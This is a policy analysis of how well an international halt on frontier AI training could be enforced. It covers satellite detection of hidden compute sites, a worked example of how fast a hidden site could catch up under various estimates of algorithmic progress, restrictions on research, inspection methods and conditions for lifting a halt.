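Officials know where the registered chips and the chip factories are, so a lower limit makes monitoring them more expensive but not impossible. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find, because they give off fewer signs and resemble more ordinary buildings. By one estimate, at most 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

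Satellites can reliably detect computing sites only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this figure comes from a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the figure assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding one, they think inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger sizes would be difficult to conceal.

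Sites too small for satellites to spot reliably could exceed the lower proposed compute limits. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations a year, so about 80 of them could reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in that time. A site just big enough for satellites to spot reliably could exceed that limit more than a hundredfold. Satellites could help enforce a limit of around $10^{26}$ FLOP, but a government that chose $10^{24}$ would depend almost entirely on sales records, searches and informants.

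### A worked example

Suppose a halt begins and inspectors miss one site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a year it can perform

$$H=10^4\times4\times10^{14}\times3.15\times10^7\approx1.3\times10^{26}\ \text{operations}.$$

Companies rarely publish what their best models took to train, so assume that the largest run before the halt used $F=5\times10^{27}$ FLOP. That is about 40 times as much as the hidden site can do in a year. The site can match the old frontier once training methods have become 40 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, that takes

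$$T=\frac{\ln(F/H)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

The halt would hold for about 3.4 years with $g=3$, 2.1 years with $g=6$, and 0.9 years with $g=60$. The training run then takes a year, so the finished model could arrive up to a year later than this.

$F$ and $H$ affect the answers only through their ratio. If the site had 100,000 chips, or if the old frontier were ten times lower, the three answers would drop to 1.3, 0.8 and 0.3 years. If the site had only 1,000 chips, they would rise to 5.5, 3.3 and 1.5 years. The assumed frontier may well be too high. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes to about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP if the chips were H100s, and several times that if they were newer.

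Matching the old frontier might not be dangerous in itself. People would still be using the old frontier models legally, so a hidden model of equal ability would add fairly little, except that its owner could leave out the safeguards. A government should worry more about how soon the site could surpass the old frontier. A model that would have taken ten times the old frontier's compute needs another tenfold gain in efficiency, which adds 2.1 years at $g=3$, 1.3 years at $g=6$ and about seven months at $g=60$.

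### How fast methods improve

The example depends heavily on $g$, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the gain at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' test scores with estimates of their training compute and gets a central figure of six. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about three by tracking how quickly the price of a given test score has fallen among open models, then removing the part due to cheaper hardware. That measures the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

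The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who is also the first author of MIRI's draft treaty. Using models released between 2023 and 2025, he found the least compute any developer had used to reach each level of ability, then measured how fast that minimum fell. It fell 60-fold a year by one way of averaging the results and 16-fold by the median. After considering other studies, he estimates 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

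Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with a range of 2 to 50, and cautions that this guess could easily change. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower estimate, a factor of about 1.6 each year when the training data and model size stay the same.

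| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years to close a 40-fold gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 3.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1.6 |
| Scher's expectation | 20 | 1.2 |
| Scher's highest average | 60 | 0.9 |

Scher's method is fragile. One reader pointed out that Scher's results for individual levels of ability range from almost no progress to a factor of nearly 20,000, and become absurdly high when models with doubtful data are included. Removing two models that the reader thought distorted the result lowered the average from about 60 to 44 but left the median at 16. The reader agreed that a factor of three is too low for what Scher was measuring, and forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year.

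Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to match an existing result with less compute. These developers can train on the leading model's outputs, and they know that the goal is possible. A hidden site trying to match the old frontier would have both advantages, so the higher estimates may suit that part of the example best. Beyond the old frontier, it would have nobody to copy. If methods improved 20-fold a year up to the frontier and only threefold a year after it, the site would need about 1.2 years to match the old models and 3.3 years in total to reach the equivalent of ten times their compute.

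All of these figures may also be too high for a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important inventions help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had put the total gain over about a decade at 22,000-fold, but it could be as low as 20-fold for very small runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from companies using old inventions on ever larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains would have looked far smaller if compute had not grown. A hidden site with a fixed number of chips could not repeat that growth. However, the 2025 paper's experiments went no higher than $10^{18}$ FLOP, far below any run that a halt would forbid.

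AI systems could push the rate the other way by doing the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or people. That happens in 49% of the simulations. In the model, it requires quick improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute. When only the second improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research.

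This is mildly encouraging for a halt, because a halt is meant to stop AI from becoming able to do more of those tasks. It is less encouraging if the models still in use can already do most of them.

### Restricting research

A government can't do much about an existing method, but it can try to slow the discovery of new ones. Barnett thinks any halt meant to last more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. In the worked example, reducing $g$ from 6 to 2 would lengthen the time to match the old frontier from 2.1 years to 5.3. That would add more time than finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips.

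In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher guesses that criminalizing such research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the guess speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 2.1 years would become about 20. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and a smaller group would do so less. If a tenfold cut in effort slowed progress only about threefold, the hidden site would need six or seven years.

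Controlling research takes far more state capacity than controlling chips, because someone has to judge which projects are forbidden and because the experiments are small. Scher cites earlier work by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than roughly $10^{21}$ FLOP to develop, an amount eight H100s could supply. That is a tenth of the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would start reviewing training runs. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

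Officials enforcing a halt would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. Scher also thinks that only tens of thousands of people, perhaps only thousands, have the skills to advance the frontier. A government could plausibly keep a list of them, though this would bother many people.

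The restrictions would have to cover training data too. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured gain in efficiency comes from better data, much of it generated by other models. A law that banned new algorithms but not better data might leave the larger source of progress unrestricted.

### How governments might check

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying research restrictions, though some are only supporting measures. The possible violators he considers are a secret government project, a known company that generally obeys the law, and academics with few resources who may believe in their work.

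He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could offer asylum to an informant's family. Inspectors might also be allowed to search any site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such searches, but no government has ever requested one, which suggests that countries may hesitate to accuse each other even when the rules allow it.

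Companies could register their research plans, and several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was going on. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. This would save much skilled labour, but inspectors would have to make sure that the company showed the system all of its code and had not found a way to fool it.

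Inspectors at large registered data centres could also review the code for every permitted training run and reject unfamiliar methods. A better method discovered in secret would then be of little use except at hidden sites. These reviews would not stop a government with enough hidden chips of its own.

A state with few experts could offer the rewards, require the signed statements and impose the criminal penalties. These would probably stop most frontier research at American companies, since a company can hardly run a large project that its staff must keep secret. They would do much less against a foreign government's secret programme. The stronger measures include phone-free offices and software that records everything researchers do on their work computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, so anyone who already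 fears the power to halt AI would have good reason to fear these powers more.

Monitoring people also becomes less useful as AI takes over the research. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, so there would be no engineers to interview or to report the project.

### When to lift a halt

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how an international halt might end. It examines eight treaties or pairs of treaties, on subjects from nuclear missiles to climate change, and finds that none sets out conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

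An end date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A period without serious accidents is only weak evidence of safety, because people would be using old models during a halt and the danger lies in new ones. Somebody who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an accident on purpose. Under MIRI's draft, the conditions for ending the halt include an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. Finke thinks a council of experts could judge whether this condition is met, but governments might refuse to be bound by its opinion.

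A technical test would be more definite, but developers might pass it too early. Finke describes a defence against misuse that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a single approach that beat it on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

Finke recommends a halt of five years. During the halt, a new organisation would draft the conditions for raising the compute limit, and the member governments would have to agree to them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to finish a frontier data centre. Finke includes this exit option partly because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up.

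After five years in the worked example, the hidden site could train a model that would have taken six times the old frontier's compute if efficiency tripled every year, or about 190 times if efficiency rose sixfold a year. The members could respond to a rival that was building openly, but they would have no warning of a hidden site. A five-year halt therefore needs either effective research restrictions or a much better way of finding chips. A halt of one or two years could hold with less, unless the hidden site were much larger or the highest estimates of $g$ were right.

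### What a year or two would be worth

Using Carlsmith's death rate, a two-year halt has to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 1.5 percentage points to save as many people alive today as a safe superintelligence might have saved in that time. If the only downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation, 0.2 points is enough. The weak government in the expected-loss model's first example lowers the risk by three points, which is enough in both cases, but only if the danger does not return when the halt ends.

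An imperfect halt would give safety researchers longer to work and governments time to prepare to enforce a longer halt, if they used it well. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitor for AI chips in less than two years, and then fit it to chips already in use. They expected inference-only chips to take at least two years to develop, and longer to produce in quantity. A two-year halt would be just about long enough to get the monitor ready, if work began on the first day with funding already agreed.
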